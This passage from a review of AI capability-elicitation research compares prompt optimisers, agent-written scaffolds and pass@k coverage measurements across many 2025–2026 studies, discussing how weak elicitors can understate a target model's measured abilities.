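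The shortfall in maths has another possible cause. Qwen3-8B wrote its prompts to correct its own mistakes, and GPT-4.1 Mini may make different ones. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the two causes because the writer stayed the same throughout. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of the puzzles and was stronger than every target, was the writer for every method that needed one. The researchers tested the best prompt for each of seven models on the seven others, using 559 puzzles.

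Of the 49 combinations, 31 raised the new model's score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. The prompt that transferred best came from Jev 1.13, a weak model that solved 7.3% of the puzzles and chooses from a list of legal moves instead of generating text. Its prompt raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than the 16.3% it averaged when the best optimiser was applied to it directly. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the model that gained most from its own optimisation, lowered the scores of five of the other seven.

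A poor match between prompt and target can thus turn a gain into a loss even when a strong model wrote the prompt. It may also explain some of GPT-4.1 Mini's shortfall in maths. The size of the chess gains is less certain because Lesort and colleagues chose the prompts by their scores on the same puzzles they used to test transfer.

They trace the idea of transferring optimised prompts to a 2020 paper by Jiang and colleagues, *How Can We Know What Language Models Know*. They also cite *RLPrompt* (2022), by Deng and colleagues, for the finding that prompts from small models work on larger ones while prompts from large models do badly on smaller ones. The chess results fit that pattern in only a few cases. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), on correcting grammar, gives a more recent example of a larger model's prompt failing on a smaller one. Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 with the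 starting prompt, 52.3 with a prompt tuned for it, and 23.6 with one tuned for Gemini. Prompts can also transfer badly between models of similar size. In *APO-DD* (2026), some prompts tuned for Qwen3.5-9B left Gemma-4-12B below its starting score on a task that involved separating overlapping conversations.

An evaluator who reuses last year's optimised prompts on a new model could therefore report a lower score than a plain instruction would have produced. Rerunning the prompt search with the new model as the target is safer, even if the same older model writes the prompts.

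### How much a better prompt can still gain

When a weak model writes the prompts, a test can understate the target's score by at most the amount the best prompt would have gained over the starting prompt. Giummarra and colleagues call this amount *headroom*, the elicitation gap for the starting prompt when only its text can change. The improvement from a better prompt is therefore only a lower bound on headroom.

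Recent reasoning models have little room to improve on some tasks. Giummarra and colleagues applied GEPA to DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek gained 5.6 points and Qwen gained 7.6. Most of DeepSeek's gain seems to have come from putting its answers in a form the scorer accepted. On HotpotQA neither model improved, and for Qwen the search returned the starting prompt. The questions in this version already included the relevant articles, so the models did not need the advice about searching that had helped GPT-4.1 Mini so much.

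In the chess study, four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one of the six optimisers. GPT-5.6 Luna did not improve with any of them, although its prompt writer was a much stronger player. If a strong elicitor finds no improvement, a weaker one that also finds none has probably missed little.

Prompts can still greatly reduce a model's measured score. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective so that it searched for wording that lowered GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 while keeping the task intact. The score fell from 76% to 10%, largely because the model copied a placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of giving its answer. A search with a reliable scorer would reject such a prompt, but an elicitor that relies on its own judgement might not notice the problem.

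In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) makes the strongest case that prompts no longer matter much. He entered the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 olympiad-level maths problems. The model made eight attempts at each problem and submitted the most common answer. With the original prompt, it averaged 39.3 correct answers over 21 runs. Nitarach then tried prompts that told it to start with small cases, work backwards, classify the problem or write code first, and also mixed these strategies across the eight attempts. He puts the effect of prompts at about two points either way, although one strategy scored 3.3 points below the average. Replacing the model with the smaller gpt-oss-20b lowered the average by about eight points, to 31.0.

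If these results are typical, a weak prompt writer does little harm to the measurement, because even a perfect one would have raised scores only slightly. But the prompts may have been poor. Nitarach used a handful of fixed strategies, with no optimiser to revise them based on the model's failures. Most strategies also had only one run, although scores with the original prompt varied from 34 to 42. The strategy of writing code first scored 41 on its first run, then 38 and 34.

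General advice of this kind may also help with some problems and hurt with others. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, studied 2,095 successive prompt revisions from an automatic optimiser. On tasks that require following a sequence of steps, revisions that told the model to monitor its reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points, and revisions that added irrelevant material with a loss of 6.0. Of the 60 associations tested, only these two remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Accuracy on the school-level maths tasks started at 97%, so no prompt could have raised it much.

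Majority voting in AIMO 3 may also have hidden the value of some prompts. According to an analysis by the competition's organisers, gpt-oss-120b finds at least one correct answer to about 45 of the 50 problems in 20 attempts, and to about 49 in 100. Majority voting missed some of these rare successes, as it did in *Large Language Monkeys*, so Nitarach limits his negative result to prompts under majority voting. A prompt that made such successes somewhat less rare could still matter in a hacking exercise, where capturing one flag is enough.

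AIMO 3 is therefore good evidence that generic advice adds little to a capable model that already reasons at length and can run code. It is weak evidence about the best prompt a search could find. It provides no evidence about how prompt writers compare, because the eight-point gap is between two target models.

Headroom can be much larger when a task depends on specialised knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip and measured how fully the programs used its processing units. Utilisation averaged 4.25% with up to ten rounds of revision but no optimised prompt. A single prompt from GEPA raised it to 26.85%. During the search, the scorer's feedback could include passages from technical manuals relevant to the model's errors, so the final prompt contained knowledge that GPT-4o had lacked or failed to apply. Some of this gain would not count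 as GPT-4o's own under the strict definition of a reasonable prompt, which excludes prompts that supply the capability. But an attacker could use the same manuals. In specialised fields such as hacking or laboratory biology, a weak elicitor may lower the measured risk mainly by failing to find the relevant information or to recognise which parts of it the target needs.

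## Scaffolds written by coding agents

A scaffold is a program, so an elicitor that writes code can change much more than the target's instructions. It can replace a tool, stop the target from repeating itself or run several attempts in parallel. In one example from *HarnessOpt-Bench*, a Scale AI benchmark, the target had to name the episode of a 1980s television series in which the hero helps to catch a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The target's search tool showed only the first 512 words of each document, and the title appeared deep inside a fan blog that opened with an unrelated production. The target identified the series but ran out of turns and guessed the title. Claude Opus 5, the elicitor, rewrote the search tool so that each result also showed the passage that best matched the query. The target's first search then returned the right passage, and the target answered correctly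 in all three attempts.

A faulty scaffold may not run at all, whereas an agent with a clumsy prompt usually still works. In *Reinforcement Building*, the elicitor added a tool that rebuilt the software and checked the target's security patch. The first version failed in 590 of 611 calls and was rejected by automatic checks, but the repaired version produced the largest gain of that search. An elicitor's programming ability may therefore matter more for scaffolds than for prompts.

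### How Meta-Harness works

Prompt optimisers such as GEPA show the elicitor a short record of recent failures. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, instead give it the complete history of the search. Their method works as follows:

1. The researchers choose a few working scaffolds and run the target with each of them on a set of search tasks.
2. The system saves each scaffold's code, scores and full transcripts in a separate folder.
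3. The elicitor, a coding agent, looks through the folders with ordinary command-line tools and decides what to read.
4. It works out why earlier scaffolds failed and writes new ones, which can be small edits or complete rewrites.
5. The system checks that the new scaffolds run, tests them on the search tasks and saves the results for the next round.

A typical search tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. A single evaluation produces up to 10 million tokens of records, whereas earlier optimisers used between 100 and 30,000 tokens at each step. In the most demanding experiment, the elicitor read a median of 82 files per round.

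In one experiment, the elicitor built much better scaffolds when it could read full transcripts. The target classified texts, for example by predicting criminal charges from case descriptions. When the elicitor saw only code and scores, its median scaffold reached 34.6% accuracy. Adding written summaries of the runs raised this to 34.9%, while full transcripts raised it to 50.0%. The elicitor was the same each time, so a low score can be due to what the elicitor could see as well as its skill. On held-out tests, the final scaffold averaged 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by people.

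Lee and colleagues deliberately put few fixed rules into the search, and they expect its results to improve automatically as coding agents improve. They think the approach became practical only in early 2026, when coding agents became good enough. Their expectation of improvement is the graded claim stated as a forecast. Their experiments did not test it, because the elicitor was always Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 was also stronger than two of their main targets, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

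One scaffold written by a coding agent for Haiku 4.5 beat all other reported results for that model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. *StarHarness* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the search for the scaffold and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks.

### Five elicitors with the same targets

*HarnessOpt-Bench* is the most direct measurement so far of how much the elicitor's skill matters. It compares five elicitors: Kimi K3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. Each one worked in three coding programs, two that all the elicitors shared and one from its own developer. In each program, each elicitor had three runs on each of four tasks, for a total of 180 core runs.

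Every elicitor started from the same simple scaffold and had three sets of test cases. It could read the target's transcripts on the development set but saw only an average score on the validation set. It could request up to 100 evaluations on each of these two sets, within a total allowance of four times the number of cases in the set. The third set stayed hidden until the elicitor had chosen its final scaffold. There was no limit on the elicitor's own computation.

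The researchers measured the *normalised gain*,

g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

A gain of 0.5 means the new scaffold closed half the distance between the starting score and a perfect score. The table gives each elicitor's average gains, with ranges across the three coding programs.

| Elicitor | OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed collection) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | GAIA (multi-step questions) |
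|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.60–0.67 | 0.46–0.55 | 0.19–0.28 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.47–0.56 | 0.22–0.45 | 0.14–0.18 | 0.27–0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47–0.57 | 0.17–0.35 | 0.08–0.15 | 0.23–0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.35–0.49 | 0.11–0.38 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.32–0.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.21–0.26 | 0.09–0.37 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.15–0.25 |

On OfficeQA, the target model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 34.1% with the starting scaffold. It reached about 74% to 78% with Opus 5's scaffolds and 48% to 51% with Terra's. An evaluator who relied on Terra would have reported a score about 25 points lower than one who relied on Opus 5.

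The researchers ranked the elicitors under the two shared coding programs and resampled the runs to check which differences were reliable. Opus 5 ranked reliably above the other four elicitors and Terra reliably below them, but the differences among the middle three were not reliable. The coding program also affected the results. On BrowseComp-Plus, Terra gained 0.37 with one program and about 0.1 with the other two, so an evaluator with only one elicitor should still try it in several programs.

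A further experiment used five successive releases from each of two model families as elicitors, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, all released between November 2025 and July 2026. The researchers ran six series on OfficeQA and GAIA, keeping the target, budget and coding program fixed within each. The rank correlation between release order and gain ranged from 0.90 to 1.00, and the newest release clearly beat the oldest in every series. The measured scores of unchanged targets thus rose over eight months of elicitor progress, as Lee and colleagues had predicted.

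These results strongly support the graded claim, but the elicitors were probably stronger than their targets. GPT-5.4-mini, the target on GAIA, is a small version of an older model and almost certainly weaker than all five elicitors. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the target on BrowseComp-Plus, and Grok Build 0.1, the target on Terminal-Bench, are probably weaker too. It is less certain that Terra is stronger than DeepSeek V4 Flash, because the benchmark did not compare elicitors and targets on the same tasks under the same scaffold. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 are older than DeepSeek V4 Flash and may come closest to an evaluator's situation, but they are not necessarily weaker than it.

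Elicitor skill could matter less or more with a stronger target. A strong target needs less help, so a poor scaffold may reduce its performance only slightly. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites several studies in which weaker targets gained more, including one where Meta-Harness helped Haiku 4.5 more than Opus 4.6. But people or a stronger model had improved the scaffolds in those studies. Elicitor skill could matter more if a weaker elicitor fails to understand a strong target's remaining mistakes.

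### How the better elicitors searched

The amount of computation did not explain the differences between runs. Among runs of the same elicitor on the same task, doubling the output tokens was associated with a change in gain of −0.005 (95% interval −0.055 to 0.029). Letting a weak elicitor think for longer may therefore not make up for its lack of skill. However, the researchers did not deliberately vary computation, so a controlled experiment could still find an effect.

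Elicitors that changed more parts of the scaffold tended to do better. The researchers listed eight parts an elicitor could edit, such as the prompt, tools, step limit and error handling. The correlation between the share of parts edited and the gain ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across the four tasks. On OfficeQA, Opus 5 edited all eight parts in every run, while Terra edited between 42% and 62% of them on average. The elicitors that edited more parts also changed more lines of code, so their success may be due as much to the amount of work they did as to the number of parts they edited.

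In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the elicitors requested full transcripts only 21 times, in 7 of the 180 runs, and those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation results tended to gain less. These results seem to conflict with the Meta-Harness experiment, in which removing the transcripts greatly hurt performance. But Lee and colleagues controlled what the elicitor could see, whereas *HarnessOpt-Bench* recorded what each elicitor chose to read, and an elicitor may read more because its scaffold keeps failing. The scores for individual cases may also have been enough to locate most failures on the *HarnessOpt-Bench* tasks.

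Some of the improvement came from using the target more. In one OfficeQA run, Opus 5 had the target research each question three times in parallel and merged the answers, then later increased the number of attempts to four, five and six. On three of the four tasks, scaffolds with higher gains also used more of the target's tokens. A plain instruction to try several times might have achieved part of these gains without a skilled elicitor.

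In 115 of the 162 runs with a validation score, the best validation score that the elicitor saw during the search was higher than the final score on the hidden set. This could be because the search favored scaffolds that scored well by luck, or because the hidden set had harder cases.

### The starting scaffold

Elicitors gain less when they start with a better scaffold. *HarnessOpt-Bench* repeated the comparison on GAIA and Terminal-Bench from three starting points. The last column shows the final score that corresponds to the average gain.

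| Task and starting scaffold | Starting score | Average normalised gain | Average final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, non-working stub | 0% | 0.310 | 31% |
| GAIA, OpenCode | 47.5% | 0.163 | 56% |
| GAIA, working research agent | 59.6% | 0.023 | 61% |
| Terminal-Bench, non-working stub | 0% | 0.309 | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench, simple command loop | 24.1% | 0.132 | 34% |
| Terminal-Bench, OpenCode | 38.0% | 0.019 | 39% |

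Final scores are higher when the elicitor starts from a better scaffold, although the gains are smaller, so the starting scaffold can matter more than the elicitor. On GAIA, Opus 5 averaged about 40% when it started from the stub, while Terra averaged 57% when it started from the research agent, even though Terra's changes usually made that agent slightly worse.

A better starting scaffold can also reduce how much a weak elicitor lowers the final score. On GAIA, the final scores of Opus 5 and Terra differed by about 22 points when they started from the stub, 12 when they started from OpenCode and 8 when they started from the research agent. On Terminal-Bench, the differences were 3, 12 and 1 points, a less regular pattern.

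Ready-made scaffolds are a useful check on the elicitor's work. The researchers ran five of them without changes, and the best scored 73.4% on OfficeQA, far more than the target achieved with Terra's scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench, the standard version of OpenCode scored 60.7%. (The version in the table connected to the target more slowly and often ran out of time.) With the same target, Opus 5's best set of runs from the simple command loop averaged 45%. Even the strongest elicitor therefore fell at least 15 points short of what the target could score, and the evaluator could have found this gap by trying existing software.

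The choice among ready-made scaffolds matters for current models too. In *SoL-Pi*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol with six of them on EdgeBench, a benchmark for AI agents. The model's average score ranged from 24.5 with OpenSquilla to 44.8 with Pi. It scored 34.7 with Codex, the scaffold made by its developer. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that the developer's scaffold brings out the model's best performance.

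A search may fail to improve on a strong starting scaffold. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) reports a search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target. The starting scaffold, Terminus 2, already solved 70.8% of the tasks. The best of ten candidates matched that score and the others did worse. The paper attributes this to there being little room for improvement, since stronger models need less scaffolding. But ten candidates are a small sample, and an elicitor unable to devise a better scaffold, even if one existed, would have produced the same result.

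### Writing a whole agent

The elicitor's skill should matter most when there is no working scaffold to improve. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had seven models build complete agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices, reviewing contracts and changing airline bookings. Each model first interviewed a simulated customer, who gave details only when asked. It then explored the company's systems, wrote the agent and tested it. The researchers scored the finished agents on new cases.

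Each builder made three agents per task. The main score takes the worst of the three results on each case and averages over the cases, so a single unusable agent reduces the task's score to zero. The table shows this strict score next to the ordinary average, for builds in which the builder wrote its own tests and used them to improve the agent.

| Builder | Strict score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
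| Claude Opus 5 | 44.7% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.9% | 53.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.3% | 51.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.1% | 24.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 10.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 4.9% |

All the builders in the table worked in the same coding program. Opus 5 reached a strict score of 59.1% in Claude Code, its developer's program, where it used about twice as many tokens. The strict score exaggerates the differences between builders, but their average scores still range from 5% to 58%. The weakest builders often failed to finish. GPT-OSS-120B accounted for 17 of the 28 builds that ended without an agent.

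The builders were also poor judges of their own work. Their test sets had a median of 7.5 cases, and 65% of the agents reached a nearly perfect score on them. Srivastava and colleagues found that, in 13 builds where Opus 4.8 still had something to improve after its first test, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on its own tests but only 3.2 points on the researchers' cases. For the three models they analysed, turning the self-testing step on or off made no detectable difference to the final score. Even a strong elicitor achieved little with further rounds of improvement when it lacked a reliable verifier.

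Part of the difference between builders came from the interviews, and would matter less in a dangerous-capability evaluation because the evaluator usually knows what the task requires. In those interviews, Opus 5 obtained 65% of the customer's requirements, while people doing the same job obtained 83%. Giving Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 the full specification raised their strict scores by 6.8 to 19.8 points. *AppSci-Bench* also compares builders with one another, not with the model inside the finished agent. Like *HarnessOpt-Bench*, it supports the graded claim but doesn't test whether a weak elicitor can bring out a strong target's abilities.

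These results look very different from those of Lin and colleagues, whose seven elicitors, including GPT-OSS-120B, produced average gains within 3.1 points of each other. The smallest, Qwen3.5-9B, had the largest average gain on the mixed practical tasks, at 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But the elicitors could write only reusable instructions for the target and, on one benchmark, prompts and stored notes. The tools and control flow stayed fixed, so a bad proposal could not break the agent.

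*Reinforcement Building* falls between the two designs, because its elicitors could add tools and change controls in a scaffold that already worked. Muse-Glimmer-30B's scaffold helped Gemma-4-31B much more than the one Gemma wrote for itself. Claude Opus 5.5's scaffold helped even more, raising the score by 32.2 points, although from a slightly higher measured starting score. Together, these experiments suggest that an elicitor's skill matters more when it has more code to write, but the tasks and budgets also differed, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is correct, it would be better to give a weak elicitor a good scaffold and let it edit mainly the instructions.

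### Moving a scaffold to another target

An evaluator might avoid a new search by reusing a scaffold that worked for an earlier model. *HarnessOpt-Bench* tested this by running every final scaffold on two more target models. The scaffolds kept only part of their gain on every task except GAIA, where the starting scaffold did nothing and so any working replacement counted as a gain. On OfficeQA, for example, one set of Opus 5's scaffolds gained 0.60 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.44 with Grok Build 0.1 and 0.11 with GPT-5.4-mini.

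Some scaffolds failed for reasons unrelated to ability. In 24 of 356 tests, the new target scored zero after its interface rejected the scaffold's requests, for example because they contained an unsupported setting. These are spurious failures under METR's definition.

Scaffolds also transfer badly when they correct one model's habits. In *Reinforcement Building*, Gemma-4-31B with its starting scaffold often repeated the same command until it reached the step limit, and 45% of its attempts ended unfinished. A new scaffold interrupted these loops and reduced that share to 0.5%. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B usually stopped too early, so interrupting loops would do little for it. Its new scaffold instructed it not to finish until a tool confirmed that the patch worked, and its score on SEC-bench rose from 4.8% to 40.8%.

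Models can often improve their own scaffolds. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on held-out tasks in all nine combinations of model and benchmark it tested. Changes that repair the environment may transfer better to other models. When Esakkiraja and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write scaffolds for itself on three benchmarks of office and technical work, its changes included removing empty values that a server would reject, setting dates by the test environment's clock and adding a calculator for financial work. Any model using the same tools could benefit from these changes.

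The researchers then gave the finished scaffolds to GPT-5.5, which was stronger than GPT-5.4 on all three benchmarks under the default scaffold.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4, default scaffold | GPT-5.4, new scaffold | GPT-5.5, default scaffold | GPT-5.5, new scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench (finding the causes of system faults) | 40.0% | 75.0% | 50.8% | 78.7% |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (IT service requests) | 23.3% | 43.7% | 37.8% | 48.5% |
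| AutomationBench (finance work) | 57.1% | 83.2% | 59.6% | 84.9% |

GPT-5.5 gained between 10.7 and 27.9 points from code written by GPT-5.4, a weaker model that had never seen GPT-5.5's mistakes. Of these scaffold experiments, this one most resembles an evaluator using an older model to test a new one, and it shows that a weaker elicitor can write useful programs for a stronger target. The gains are probably somewhat too high because the scores include tasks that GPT-5.4 used during its search. However, GPT-5.4's own gains on held-out tasks alone were 31.7, 15.1 and 29.3 points, so most of the improvement was not limited to the search tasks.

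The experiment does not measure how much of GPT-5.5's ability the scaffolds failed to elicit. GPT-5.5 gained about half as much as GPT-5.4 on EnterpriseOps-Gym, perhaps because it needed less help or because the scaffold did not address its remaining mistakes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to use a stronger elicitor to write a scaffold for GPT-5.5 on the same tasks and compare the scores.

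## Which tasks an optimised scaffold reaches

GPT-5.5's score on ITBench rose sharply when it used the scaffold that GPT-5.4 had written. A model's score can rise because it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved some of the time (a gain in *reliability*) or because it solves tasks it never solved before (a gain in *coverage*). Coverage matters more when someone can try many times and needs only one success, as is often true of an attacker probing a computer network.

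### Measuring coverage with pass@k

Researchers measure coverage with pass@k, the expected share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. At k = 1 it equals the ordinary average score. To estimate it, they run each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and count the successes, c. The chance that k attempts drawn from those n include a success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

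where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The average over all tasks is the benchmark's pass@k.

Suppose a model solves a task in 5 of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@20, the estimated chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds, is 68%. The 68% comes from the estimator that *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) recommends. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, where c is the number of successes in n attempts and k is 20, gives 64% here and is too low on average.

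A system that solves more tasks than another with one attempt at each can solve fewer with 20. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) illustrates this with three imaginary tasks. On each attempt, system A solves them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.001, and system B with probabilities of 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. With one attempt per task, A is expected to solve 53% of the tasks and B 13%. With 20 attempts, B is expected to solve 84% and A only 67%, because A almost never solves the third task.

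### A small model with a better scaffold against a larger model

Kim and colleagues applied pass@k to scaffolds in October 2026. On each benchmark, they compared three setups: a model with a basic scaffold, the same model with a scaffold that Claude Opus 5 had optimised through Meta-Harness, and a stronger reference model with the basic scaffold.

| Benchmark | Test tasks | Target | Stronger reference | Attempts per task |
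|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease (diagnosis from symptoms) | 212 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 64 |
| LawBench (criminal charges from case descriptions) | 100 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 64 |
| USPTO (starting materials of chemical reactions) | 100 | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 64 |
| HotpotQA (questions across articles) | 300 | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 128 |
| AppWorld (tasks in simulated apps) | 168 | GPT-OSS-120B, medium reasoning effort | GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 128 |

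In the first three benchmarks, the basic scaffold showed the model some labelled examples. The optimised scaffold built a memory from such examples and retrieved the ones relevant to each case.

| Benchmark and measure | 20B, basic scaffold | 20B, optimised scaffold | 120B, basic scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, pass@1 | 82.08% | 84.66% | 85.08% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@64 | 95.75% | 94.81% | 95.75% |
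| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.86% | 44.00% | 27.95% |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53% | 56% | 60% |
| USPTO, pass@1 | 6.25% | 9.64% | 16.94% |
| USPTO, pass@64 | 28% | 32% | 35% |

On LawBench, the optimised 20B system beat the 120B model by 16.05 points with one attempt per case (pass@1). The lead was gone by 11 attempts, and at 64 the 20B system trailed by 4 points. The optimised scaffold solved 49 of the 53 cases that the basic one had solved, plus 7 others. Most of its gain over the basic scaffold came from solving the same cases more reliably, as those 49 accounted for 21.02 of the 25.14 points gained at pass@1.

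The pass@64 figure for Symptom2Disease provides almost no evidence of skill, because someone guessing at random among its 22 diagnoses would be right at least once in 64 attempts about 95% of the time. LawBench and USPTO require open-ended answers, which are much harder to guess.

Coverage also depends on how much the attempts vary. The researchers ran the classification models at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, so attempts differed mainly because of new examples or a rebuilt memory. When they built the memory only once, LawBench coverage fell from 56% to 53%, while pass@1 barely changed. A difference of a few points at 64 attempts may therefore reflect the variety of the attempts as much as the model's ability. The shortfall against the 120B model was repeatable, though, since the scaffolds from all three optimisation runs had lower coverage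 than that model at 64 attempts across the three classification tasks combined.

A scaffold can also reduce coverage when the tasks change. On three new classification datasets, the share of cases that GPT-OSS-20B solved in 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower with the optimised scaffold than with the basic one. The optimised scaffold's code chose a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. For Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages that each have one correct label, it chose a prompt that allowed several. When a customer needed a new card and lived in the United States, the model gave two labels, so its answer was wrong even though one of the labels was correct.

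### The shortfall on hard tasks

Kim and colleagues looked most closely at two scaffolds for Qwen3-8B. With either one, the model beat the larger Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA overall when each had one attempt per question. On the questions labelled hard in the benchmark, it did not beat the larger model with either scaffold at any number of attempts.

| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Basic scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger reference |
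|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% |
| AppWorld | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% |

The final choice of scaffold did not cause the HotpotQA shortfall. Kim and colleagues tested all 40 candidates from one run, and every one scored below Qwen3-32B on hard questions at every number of attempts. They then repeated the search with a larger share of hard questions. Pass@1 on hard questions rose from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with the larger model's 59.51%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.17%, so the model solved hard questions more reliably but did not solve more of them within 128 attempts.

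These differences are small in absolute terms. The HotpotQA percentages are consistent with a set of 41 hard questions, of which the basic scaffold solved 29, the optimised scaffolds 29 or 30, and the larger model 32. All 40 candidates faced the same questions, so their shared failure is much weaker evidence than failure on 40 separate tests would be.

The AppWorld results are more favourable to scaffolds. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 63 hard tasks. The optimised scaffolds raised the number solved from 52 to between 56 and 58, and the better one matched the same model at high reasoning effort. In a further HotpotQA experiment, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised scaffold solved 89.00% of all questions within 128 attempts, while GPT-OSS-120B with the basic scaffold solved 85.33%. The study is strong evidence that average scores exaggerate gains in coverage, but only moderate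 evidence that scaffolds cannot extend a model's reach on hard tasks.

### When a scaffold opens a new task

A new scaffold increased coverage by making the question about the producer of *Blow Out* solvable. Qwen3-8B never found the article it needed until the new scaffold changed its second search, which raised its success rate to 98%. The old scaffold had produced no successes in 128 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 2.3%, so more attempts with it would have been a poor substitute for the new scaffold.

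Kim and colleagues suggest that scaffolds help more when a model interacts with an environment, because a different action can bring in new information. In classification, the scaffold can only rearrange information the model already has.

The game results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. On one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 11.8 out of 100 when it revised its play under a fixed scaffold, and 100 when it could also write its own instructions and tools, such as one for comparing successive frames. Here too, an average gain concealed losses, as Terra scored lower on 6 of the 25 games when it could rewrite the scaffold.

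### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

Kim and colleagues took their method from a debate about reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model's successful attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original 32-billion-parameter model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, but narrowed the range of problems they could solve. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar, smaller case in which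 a model answered 29 school-level maths problems correctly only after training, although the original model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that pass@k counts lucky answers. They counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, and found that the trained model scored higher than the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, with some manual checks.

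A reply from November 2026, *Steepest Paths First*, attributes much of this kind of gain to the prompt. Training raised coverage sharply when the prompt template suppressed the original model's reasoning. When the original model used the template that let it reason, the two models' coverage of harder maths problems at 256 attempts was within 0.4 points. With a poor template, an evaluator could mistake an ability the original model already had for one that training created.

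Other experiments found wider coverage, mostly on tasks that the original model rarely solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built small models whose initial training contained only problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, but when it used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, it raised pass@128 on longer problems.

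In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search for information. They tested it on 100 HotpotQA questions that required one search to build on another. With 64 attempts at each question, the model solved 81, compared with 77 before training. It solved five questions it had not solved before and failed one it had, a difference that could be due to chance.

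Overall pass@k can stay flat or fall even when a model has begun to solve new hard problems, because losses on easy ones can offset those gains. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on hard problems widened coverage the most, but that prolonged training on them made models forget easier ones.

Even a real rise in pass@k need not mean that the model has learned a new method. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on maths and tested it on BoxNet, a planning task it had rarely solved. Pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet but usually fell on maths. They prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can produce both effects just by changing how often an LLM uses each of its existing strategies.

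The same arithmetic applies to scaffolds. If a model uses the right strategy once in 2,000 attempts, it has a 6% chance of using it at least once in 128 attempts. If a new scaffold raises the rate to one in 20, that chance is 99.9%. The task looks newly solvable, although the model could have solved it before with enough attempts. Coverage therefore depends on the number of attempts allowed.

### Is the limit in the elicitor or the target?

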